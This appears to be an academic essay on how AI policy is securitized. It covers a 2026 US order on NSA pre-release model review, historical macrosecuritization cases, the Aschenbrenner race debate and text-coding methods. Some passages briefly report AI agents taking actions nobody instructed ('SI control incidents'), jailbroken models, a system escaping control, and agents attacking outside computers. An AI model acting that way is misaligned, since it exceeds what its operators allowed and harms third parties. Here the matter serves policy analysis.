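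2. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, consults other officials and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer who chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select these partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

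Section 3(c) then rules out reading any of this as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order says that the NSA director determines the threshold, but it is less clear about who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as giving the director both jobs, with no outside check on either. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor sets a deadline for public release. The 30-day period covers only the time before the partners receive the model, though many press accounts described it as a wait before public release. A company and the government could in principle restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

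### Which decisions moved?

The order does not declare an emergency or claim that the nation's survival is at stake. Its opening section praises the American AI industry and refers to "new national security considerations" that agencies need to coordinate on. A researcher who looked only for threat logic would find a few phrases about threats and adversaries, and might reasonably conclude that little had happened.

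The change is easier to see in who tests the models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. As late as May 2026, it announced that major companies would share unreleased models with the government, although Gold and Holmes found that the announcement was no longer on the department's website. Under the order, the lead agencies consult NIST along with several other bodies, and the NSA director makes the central judgment. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, calls this "a significant institutional choice".

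Biden's 2023 order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing*, 2026), and companies reported to the Commerce Department. Trump's order invokes no such law and compels no company, but it puts an intelligence agency in charge of the standard. Biden's order therefore looks more exceptional in its legal authority, while Trump's looks more exceptional in its choice of who judges the models.

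Companies can decline to hand over a model before release, but they have no say in whether the NSA builds its benchmark. Breaking Defense (2026) puts this strongly, saying that developers cannot opt out of the agency's oversight. Presumably, though, the NSA could examine an uncooperative company's model only after release, when the review would no longer serve its main purpose.

The order also changes the government's reasons for taking an interest in AI. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* observes that officials now deal with developers on grounds of national security rather than consumer protection or civil rights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar shift in federal policy, from aligning AI systems with human values towards protecting them and other computers from attack.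 Three days after the order, the president told the security agencies in a memorandum to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The same agencies were thus becoming both judges and large users of these models.

Some of the evidence fits the Paris account less well. The Treasury leads the new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, so not everything went to the security agencies. The order also brings no new money, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the clearinghouse. If funding reflects a government's priorities, this was not a high one. Officials had also spoken repeatedly about Mythos in the weeks before the order. A company's warning seems to have raised the issue, and officials then decided among themselves how to respond.

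### A voluntary framework that nobody published

The administration finished its framework for working with developers by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not release it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or disclose that it had taken place. Most of what is known about participation comes from the companies. Altman, for instance, said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

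*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers had read the framework and that open-source developers had mostly been left out. A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. In June, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) had warned that freedom of information requests would yield nothing. The group Protect Democracy did obtain 132 pages after making a request and suing, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says that they reveal the framework only "very partly". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

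The review had begun to affect releases before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only".

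The think tank opposes the administration, and OpenAI did agree to the request. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers against Anthropic's models, which gave OpenAI good reason to agree. Section 3(c) offered little protection against similar treatment, because it limits only how officials may read that section of the order, not their powers under other laws. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that the voluntary process could "harden into de facto compliance expectations", and with GPT-5.6 this seems to have happened in less than a month.

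Just Security suggests that the largest companies accept such an arrangement because they gain from it, since they help write the rules and can use the state's approval to keep smaller rivals out. Bigo's account of security professionals is compatible with this, as he includes private firms among those who compete to define a danger and sell the means to control it. The explanation is plausible for the framework as a whole, but it does not fit the GPT-5.6 episode well, because there a leading developer delayed the broad launch of its own model.

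### Do the new names matter?

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI. In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped "safety" without adding "security", and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation. Even so, he gave the centre a list of priorities much like the British one.

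The American centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an executive order that requires officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name follows that rule, so we can infer almost nothing from it about the centre's work.

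The centre's working practices have changed more. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports, citing two anonymous former officials, that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems and has no permanent director. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. These facts support the worry about secrecy, but a body this short of money and leadership hardly looks like a winner in a contest between security agencies, and its weakness may partly explain why it stopped publishing.

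An institute with "security" in its name can still publish its findings. The British institute has kept publishing under its new name, and in December 2025 it released a general report on trends in frontier AI.

The American centre still publishes some things too. On 16 October 2026 it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) go beyond their instructions. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the document introduces a new official category, the "SI control incident", in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed. This differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which someone attacks a computer system. An event does not count as a control incident if an attacker tricked the agent into it.

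The Paris School studies definitions like this one. Once officials have a category, they can count cases, and some agency then has to keep the count and explain why it is rising. For now the practices are voluntary and anyone can read them, so companies and critics can argue about the definition before its use becomes routine.

### A demonstration and a task force

In April 2026 members of the US House of Representatives watched a closed-door demonstration of jailbroken AI models, meaning models whose safeguards had been bypassed. This comes closer to a securitizing move than the executive order does, because it showed lawmakers a danger. But the public could not watch, so voters could not judge whether the demonstration was representative or merely frightening. By August members of Congress had introduced bills including the AI Kill Switch Act, although the timing alone does not show that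 the demonstration prompted them. Some members also wanted more evidence made public and had begun to ask why CAISSI no longer published its reports.

The Super Intelligence Force followed in October. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes it as a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton, a lawyer with no background in technology, gave an unusual account of the danger: "The risk of not being first is high." Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that he had 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. The task force is also to review how officials learn about breaches and other incidents, and to recommend improvements the government can make under existing authorities, without asking Congress.

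Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon's chief technology officer show an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. The membership only partly supports his reading, since the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and the head of the government's personnel office.

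The task force's first known dealings with the companies also looked more like financial regulation than intelligence work, which may owe something to Clayton's earlier career as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 3 December its members met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have independent committees of their boards review compliance by 31 January 2027. Although the administration had put its intelligence chief in charge of AI, the White House used its announcement of these plans to calm people down, repeating the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

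### If every routine counts, what doesn't?

Critics usually object that the Paris School makes securitization too easy to find. Every government keeps databases and every agency defends its budget. If these practices are enough to count as securitization, the concept covers most of public administration, and Wæver's complaint about the widened idea of security applies to it too.

In its directive of 10 June, CISA told federal agencies to rely less on fixed severity scores when deciding which software flaws to fix first. Biometric Update calls the directive the clearest enforceable measure that a civilian agency issued after the executive order. It concerns security and changes a routine, but it would be odd to say that it securitized anything, because CISA had issued binding directives of this kind for years and was already responsible for securing federal agencies' networks.

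Defenders of the Paris approach can reply that some changes of routine matter more than others, and that an observer can identify them by checking whether a decision passed to a body whose main task is security and whether fewer people can now see the evidence behind it. Neither is true of CISA's directive or, taken by itself, the centre's latest change of name. The threshold for a covered frontier model is different, because the judgment went to the head of an intelligence agency.

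It is harder to say whether fewer people can now see the evidence, because the earlier arrangement was not very open either. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Some secrecy is also sensible. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A secret test leaves the public to trust the experts, a problem close to what scholars call technification, but that alone does not make the test exceptional.

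*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) offers a better comparison, with American export controls. For decades these controls have used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them even though officials kept their methods of assessment secret. Under the AI framework, the government keeps the threshold and the procedure secret as well as the test, which it does not do for other technologies with both civilian and military uses. This departure is fairly modest, but one can describe it without guessing at anybody's motives.

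Copenhagen scholars can also answer with "institutionalized" securitization, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde allowed for in 1998. It occurs when a danger has been familiar for so long that nobody needs to argue that it is urgent. Their example was the Dutch dikes. On this view, the NSA can work in secret because earlier governments persuaded earlier audiences that foreign enemies made secrecy necessary, so the declaration came long before anyone built a frontier model. This seems right about where the agency's privileges came from, but it doesn't explain why officials in 2026 extended them to the testing of commercial AI when NIST was already doing that work. Explaining that requires the kind of evidence Bigo collected, about which officials were involved and what each of them wanted.

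Proposed reforms offer a way to check whether the shift will last. The Federation of American Scientists wants independent research centres to assess the government's standards for evaluating models, and it wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. If the administration adopted the plan, part of the judgment would return to a civilian body and outsiders could see the rules for early access, even if no one announced that AI had stopped being a security matter.

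## Is the nation or humanity to be protected?

The NSA reviews frontier models to protect the United States, while the scientists who drew up the IDAIS red lines wanted to protect everyone. Both groups think AI is dangerous, but their referent objects differ, and this affects which measures look sensible. A lead over rivals is a form of protection if the nation is in danger, but if humanity is in danger, a race for that lead may be part of the problem, and restraint on all sides makes more sense.

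In national securitization, the nation is the referent object, or the thing to be protected, and rivals are usually the threat. Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) sets out macrosecuritization, which is securitization on a scale above the state. The Cold War is the standard example, because each bloc claimed to defend a way of life for the whole world and treated dozens of local conflicts as part of that struggle. In debates about AI, the referent object is usually humanity.

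Buzan and Wæver had reasons to expect humanity to do badly as the object to be protected. States and other groups of middling size can easily present each other as threats. In their 1998 book with de Wilde, Buzan and Wæver argued that rivalry between states, nations or civilizations reinforces itself, because hostility from outside strengthens each group's sense of being a "we". Humanity has no rival group outside it, and no parliament or government that could accept a claim on its behalf. A president who says that China threatens America can address Congress, the armed forces and the voters, while a scientist who says that AI threatens humanity has to persuade many governments, each of which answers to its own nation.

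Some people who warn about AI partly make up for humanity's lack of a hostile outsider by treating a future AI system as one, though this enemy has no history of past wars to make it vivid.

### Ten warnings on behalf of humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity. He defended his thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023), and died in a fire in Montreal five months later.

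Sears examined ten attempts at macrosecuritization, the earliest from the 1940s. In each, someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue called it an existential threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary action. Because he included attempts regardless of their result, many of them are failures.

He treated four cases as at least partial successes: the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter (the prospect that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun). The failures were the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, the loss of biodiversity, and AI.

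Sears counts a warning as failed if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) recounts that Sears also asked why the great powers came to agree that some threats, but not others, were existential and required extraordinary action. Governments may agree about a danger and then do too little, or reduce it for their own reasons without such agreement.

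Sears blamed the great powers because, without a world government, only they can act for humanity on the necessary scale. His abstract, which appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes a contest between two security narratives. "Humanity securitization" allows the great powers to agree, while national securitization leads them to put their own power first. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the distribution of power was, which domestic actors influenced the state, and what leaders believed about the threat. He concluded that macrosecuritization fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

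### How control of the atom failed

Sears's earliest case began in 1944, before the first atomic bomb existed, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and propose joint control. Neither agreed. After Hiroshima the idea gained powerful supporters. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up an atomic energy commission to find a way to eliminate atomic weapons.

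In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and all the plants that could produce material for a bomb. No state would have to trust another's promises, because any nation found running such a plant itself would already have broken the rules.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead", a very clear example of humanity securitization. But he had added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterward.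 On 1 July the Americans tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Baruch's speech shows why a speaker's words are a poor guide to the framing that governs a policy. He spoke for humanity, but his plan preserved an American monopoly for however long it took to negotiate and build the new authority. Gromyko's plan would have ended that monopoly before anyone could inspect Soviet factories. Each proposal was reasonable from its own country's standpoint.

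This fits Sears's account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which two states that distrusted each other could not agree on who should disarm first. If fear of the rival explains both the national framing and the plan's failure, the framing may have had little effect of its own.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but puts less weight on rivalry and emphasizes timing. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity at all. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea, according to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. By the time the danger was widely recognized, armies and alliances depended on the weapons.

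Nuclear deterrence also appears to make major wars rarer, but if it fails, the war would be far worse. Citizens and leaders today get most of the benefit, while later generations bear much of the risk, so each generation can find it reasonable to keep the weapons a little longer. The author thinks AI might create a similar temptation if each step towards a more capable model is profitable and carries only a small risk. Even a country without any rival might then keep developing more capable models for too long.

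Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also look beyond great-power rivalry to how people think about time, since a warning of extinction requires people to imagine that humanity's time might run out. They hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, although Sears counted efforts against proliferation and nuclear winter as successes. With only ten cases, reclassifying even two matters a good deal.

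### A ban on germ weapons, and the programme that survived it

A good test of whether framing matters apart from rivalry would be a case in which the rivals stayed hostile but still reached agreement. The ban on biological weapons comes close, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it while they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War.

The American germ weapons programme dated from the Second World War. In 1969 President Nixon ordered a review of it, and Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, argued that the weapons did the country more harm than good. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons were much cheaper, so American research might show poorer states how to acquire a means of mass killing they could not otherwise afford.

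On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological warfare, ordered the destruction of the stocks and limited research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins the following February. No treaty yet required him to do this. He spoke of mankind holding the seeds of its own destruction, but his government also had an ordinary military reason to get rid of the weapons.

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this condition in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It was the first multilateral agreement to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, as the preface to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* notes.

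Belfield doubts that this should count as a success. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a senior official in that programme, recalled in his memoir that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. The convention had no inspectors who might have corrected their mistake or exposed their own work. Enforcement is still unresolved. *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Trump promised American leadership on it in a speech to the UN in September 2025. Belfield suggests the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of agreement between great powers.

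The convention succeeded on paper, in that the great powers agreed to it, but it was at best a partial success in reducing the danger. Even so, the United States gave up a weapon that threatened everyone after concluding that the weapon was bad for its own country. Reasoning about the national interest helped to produce the kind of restraint that, on Sears's account, it usually prevents.

### The race as seen from Washington and Beijing

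In the United States, the national framing of AI is usually a race. Vice President JD Vance warned the Paris summit in February 2025 about "hostile foreign adversaries" who were turning AI into a weapon, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts. That July, the Trump administration titled its national AI plan *Winning the Race*. Companies use similar language when they write to the government. Amazon, for example, linked "technological dynamism and open markets", which benefit the company, to the country's national security interests.

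A race need not be about survival, even when the people running it talk as if it were. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses work by Barnhart, who studied the race to the moon and found that much of the competition was about prestige. She suggests that the rivalry over AI may also be partly about prestige. If so, both governments would still have plenty to compete over after agreeing to limit dangerous systems.

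Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Many Chinese accounts blame the country's nineteenth-century defeats by foreign powers on its failure to industrialize, so a warning about missing the next technological revolution needs little explanation. Zeng also points to the Communist Party's concern for the security of its rule and to growing tension with the United States.

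The audience in Zeng's study differs from the one in most Western cases. A minister in a democracy may need a vote before she can act, whereas the leadership in Beijing already has the authority. But it cannot build an AI industry by itself, so it uses securitization to persuade mayors to find land and money, and firms to invest in the technologies it has chosen. Nobody has to suspend a rule, so a strict Copenhagen scholar might say that nothing exceptional had happened.

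Zeng thinks this could undermine the government's own aims for AI. American politicians can also read language meant for provincial officials. A politician who wants to restrict chip sales to China can quote Chinese officials on the strategic importance of AI, and a Chinese official can then quote the American restrictions as proof that China must rely on itself. The 1998 book described this kind of self-reinforcing rivalry.

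Chinese officials speak differently abroad. An opinion article in the Inquirer notes that China calls AI safety "a global public good" and says that a few nations should not monopolize the governance of its risks. The statement's referent object is humanity, but it also serves the interests of a country that fears being excluded from making the rules. Like Baruch's plan, it can be read as either sincere or self-interested.

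Even a sincere agreement on wording might achieve little. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* attributes the failure to coordinate on AI less to a conflict of values than to the lack of "a shared reference object". Officials in different countries all say "safety" and "risk", but their institutions have different things in mind when they regulate AI.

### *Situational Awareness* and its critics

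Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national framing in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to do AI research themselves, which would accelerate progress until they far exceeded human abilities. He argued that the first country to build such systems would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over states with nuclear weapons, and concluded that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected the American government to take charge through a secret programme he called "the Project", much like the one that built the atomic bomb.

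Aschenbrenner also considered the danger from AI itself. He argued that making AI safe takes time, and that only a country with a comfortable lead has that time. The United States could take an extra six months to make its systems safe at the most dangerous stage if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by one or two months. He therefore presented the national goal of staying ahead as a means to the universal goal of protecting humanity.

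A critic soon applied Sears's thesis to the essay. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and only six of "humanity", and found that Aschenbrenner used "existential" more often for the race with China than for the risk from AI. In his view, Aschenbrenner was not merely describing a race but helping to start one. Several of his objections concern the lead itself:

- A state that thinks its survival depends on being ahead is unlikely to slow down once it is. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.
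- If a rival believed that the Project was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack first. Aschenbrenner's claim about a decisive advantage therefore makes his own plan more dangerous.
- Once the work moves into the security establishment, scientists who worry about safety lose influence, as many atomic scientists did after 1945.

The critic also accused Aschenbrenner of arguing in a circle by dismissing a pause because of the race with China and then supporting the race because a pause was not an option.

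The critic instead proposed that experts present AI as a threat to everyone. He thought a halt might be easier to agree on than nuclear disarmament, because nobody yet has superintelligence to give up and very few organizations could afford to build it. The heads of the leading companies had also signed the 2023 extinction statement, so they would find it hard to deny the danger later.

Some of the readers who objected did not admire Aschenbrenner. One said he had finished the critique without understanding why a humanity-wide framing was feasible for AI, an unusual technology that may not follow the pattern of earlier ones. Another pointed out that commercial and military incentives could matter as much as rhetoric, in which case persuading people to use different words would change little. A third thought that neither a pause nor macrosecuritization was likely under a second Trump presidency,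 and that national security officials were the people in Washington most likely to listen.

They also questioned how much Sears's history could prove. The critic had written that national framing is dangerous "definitionally" if it leads to macrosecuritization failure. A reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition, and the critic conceded that he had put the point badly. Sears defines macrosecuritization failure to include failing to deal with the danger, so the question is whether national framing causes that failure, and only evidence from the cases can answer it. The critic considered historical analogies like these useful but limited. He also said that doubts about his preferred framing were no reason to adopt Aschenbrenner's, since governments could regulate AI without securitizing it.

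The sceptics' political forecast has held up fairly well. In 2026, officials who spoke of protecting American networks obtained a pre-release review from a president who dismissed the fear of AI, while scientists who spoke for humanity were still asking for binding red lines. However, private companies still build the frontier models, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over that work. National framing has so far led to a more modest result than either he or his critic had in mind.

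Aschenbrenner and his critic disagree mainly about whether a lead over China would improve safety. Aschenbrenner was confident that researchers could learn to control superintelligent systems within months if they had the time. Anyone who shares that confidence has a reason to want a lead, but those who think the problem may take decades do not, because no plausible lead would last that long.

### When does protecting the nation protect everyone?

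Sears and the critic describe the two framings as competitors, which they often are. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that national securitization and macrosecuritization can work together, even though the emphasis on national security often clashes with global needs. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly says of nuclear weapons that a state that neglects humanity's survival also undermines its own. The framings cannot always conflict, because the people who would die in a global catastrophe include the people of every nation.

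Looking at particular measures is more useful. The link between protecting the nation and protecting humanity is positive when a measure does both, and negative when the measure protects the nation, or seems to, by making others less safe. One way to tell the two kinds of link apart is to ask whether a government would still want the measure if its rival copied it.

Safeguards against biological misuse pass this test easily. An American company may train its model to refuse help with making a dangerous virus because the US government fears an attack on American cities. The safeguard also protects people in China, since an epidemic that starts in Chicago can reach Shanghai within days. If a Chinese company adds the same safeguard, Americans are safer still. Neither country gives up much that it would want to use. The link could turn negative if a government kept an unrestricted version for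 its own laboratories. Even if it used the model only to develop vaccines, rivals would have to trust that claim, and the Soviet reaction to Nixon's announcement suggests they might not.

Protecting model weights is harder to classify. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the training and can usually remove its safeguards. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep them from China. Someone concerned only with humanity could support the same locks and background checks, because they would make a dangerous model harder for terrorists as well as spies to steal and leave fewer people able to misuse it. Protection also makes it less risky for a careful developer to slow down, since a thief cannot suddenly wipe out its lead. Even Aschenbrenner's critic accepted that better cybersecurity was valuable, though he thought ordinary politics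 could provide it.

But securing model weights can also support a race. A government that is sure nobody can steal its model may feel free to build something more dangerous, and a rival that can no longer see what is happening inside the laboratory may assume the worst. The same security measures help humanity if the developer uses the time to make the system safe, but may harm it if the developer uses the time to get further ahead.

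The end of the American biological weapons programme is a high-stakes example of a positive link. Nixon's government would have been glad for every other state to copy the decision. It did not wait for proof that Moscow would follow, because the weapons added so little to American security that ending the programme was worthwhile either way. Few AI companies or governments see their most capable models as so dispensable, since these could bring wealth and military power as well as danger. Narrow limits on particular uses of AI are therefore a closer parallel to Nixon's decision than a general halt would be.

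A race to build superintelligence first fails the test because only one side can win it. Aschenbrenner would reply that the winner's values matter to everyone, and that humanity would be better off if a democracy won. This makes "the free world" a referent object somewhere between the nation and humanity, as in the Cold War. People outside that world may not feel protected by it. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a similar suspicion about appeals to humanity in *Existential security*, asking whether even a policy for the survival of humanity might serve to globalize power.

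### A telephone line between rivals

Trump and Xi's summit at the White House in September 2026 tested these ideas in practice. Afterwards, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. Beijing's statement a day later referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Americans said both sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese said only that they valued Washington's use of it.

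A channel of this kind has a precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Each government still regarded the other as its main enemy, but both wanted to avoid a war that began by mistake, and the line was useful to one side only if the other had it too. The AI channel has the same positive link, because an American official who learns early that an AI system has escaped control in China can protect American networks. Chinese officials would benefit in the same way from early warning of an escape in the United States.

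This is still far from what Sears meant by success. The two presidents did not jointly declare AI an existential threat, and governments can exchange warnings and hold talks without exceptional measures. The national framing continued alongside the dialogue. Within days of the summit Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and in October the head of his new task force said that the danger lay in not being first. The same administration held both framings at once, which suggests that they are not strictly incompatible. It could do so because neither country has to give up its place in the race to keep a telephone line open.

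Using the channel will be harder than announcing it was. Both sides need to agree on what counts as an incident, and the American definition of a "control incident" in October was voluntary guidance for companies, not an agreement with China. Officials also need a reason to report their own country's failures. Had the channel existed in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, American officials would have had to decide whether to tell Beijing. Concern for humanity would have given them good reason to, since a Chinese laboratory might be about to make the same mistake, but officials thinking only of the race with China would have worried about showing a rival where the country's leading AI company was weak.

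## How can securitization be measured in texts about AI?

Officials talk about AI so often that a determined reader can find a quotation to support almost any account of how a government sees it. Counting across many texts is fairer, but researchers first have to decide what to count. Securitization involves at least four things, which leave different kinds of evidence:

1. Security words, such as "threat", "adversary" or "national security". A computer can find these in seconds.
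2. A full securitizing move, in which the speaker says that something valued may not survive and calls for exceptional measures. To find one, someone has to follow the argument.
3. Acceptance by the audience. The evidence is in votes, amendments and replies, and hardly any of it is in the speaker's own text.
4. The measure that follows. Here the researcher needs laws, budgets and the ordinary rule that the measure sets aside.

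Nearly all text research on AI stops at the first or second of these, and even the step from words to moves is easy to get wrong. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) sorts AI policy texts into topics by their recurring phrases. One of its national security topics, reasonably labelled as defence authorization and fiscal provisions, has "emergency deficit control" among its leading phrases. The phrase comes from the title of a 1985 American budget law and has nothing to do with emergency powers, but a simple count of the word "emergency" would have recorded it as a sign of alarm.

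### Twenty-five texts and thirty codes

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells avoided this mistake by reading their twenty-five American texts closely. They searched government websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They added statements by scientists and other experts, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with thirty codes, or short labels for what a passage is about. They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. The most frequent code was "security", with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk", with 1,135. They used "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times.

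These totals are weak evidence about American debate in general, because the government documents in the sample were chosen because they discussed security or risk. Comparisons between documents are more informative. The main one is between President Biden's 2023 executive order and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress.

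| Share of all codings in the document | Biden's executive order | Commission's report |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the order mostly follows risk logic and the report mostly follows threat logic, and that an institution's mandate shapes its language. This is plausible, but the two documents also had different purposes. A president's order tells agencies what to do, so it has to discuss rules, while a commission on national security would almost inevitably discuss the armed forces. The percentages can't show how much of the difference comes from how each body saw AI and how much from what it had to write about.

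The militarization code evidently picks up military subjects as well as military threats. It accounts for 43.7 per cent of the codings in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, four times the commission's share. The service's analysts explain issues to members of Congress and do not campaign for measures, and the report covered military uses because its subject was AI and national security.

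There is also some doubt about which of the commission's reports they coded. They cite the interim report of November 2019 and count 696 references to China. But the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim report* (2019) has only 96 pages, so it would need an average of more than seven references per page. The final report seems a more likely source. It came out on 1 March 2021 and has 756 pages, according to TWZ's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021).

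The contrast with Biden's order might well hold despite such a mix-up. The date matters more for the second suggestion that threat language came mostly from Trump's first administration and risk language from Biden's. A report from March 2021 appeared under Biden, although the commission had done most of its work under Trump. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call their own suggestion inconclusive.

A more general weakness is that they report no test of coder agreement, in which two people code the same passages independently and compare results. Some of their classifications are debatable. They class the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence as threat-based because it names extinction and, as they read it, calls for urgent action, but its mild wording could lead an equally careful coder to class it as risk-based. Without a test, nobody knows how many of the study's other classifications are equally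 debatable.

Still, close reading revealed that two texts made no security claim, one of them a speech about AI by the American secretary of state. A search for security words would probably have found some in both. The study is good evidence that American institutions talked about AI in more than one way, but much weaker evidence of how common each way was.

### A finding that rests on one word

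Guo and Zhang automated more of the analysis. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, they analysed official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025, as semantic networks, in which each term is a point and a line joins two terms that tend to occur near each other. They moved a 15-word window through the texts one step at a time, treating phrases such as "high risk" as single words, and recorded which terms appeared in the same window.

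To measure how closely two terms belong together they used normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The fraction inside the first logarithm is the ratio of how often the terms share a window to how often they would by chance. Dividing by −ln p(x, y) keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score of 0 means the terms share a window as often as expected by chance, and 1 means neither appears in a window without the other.

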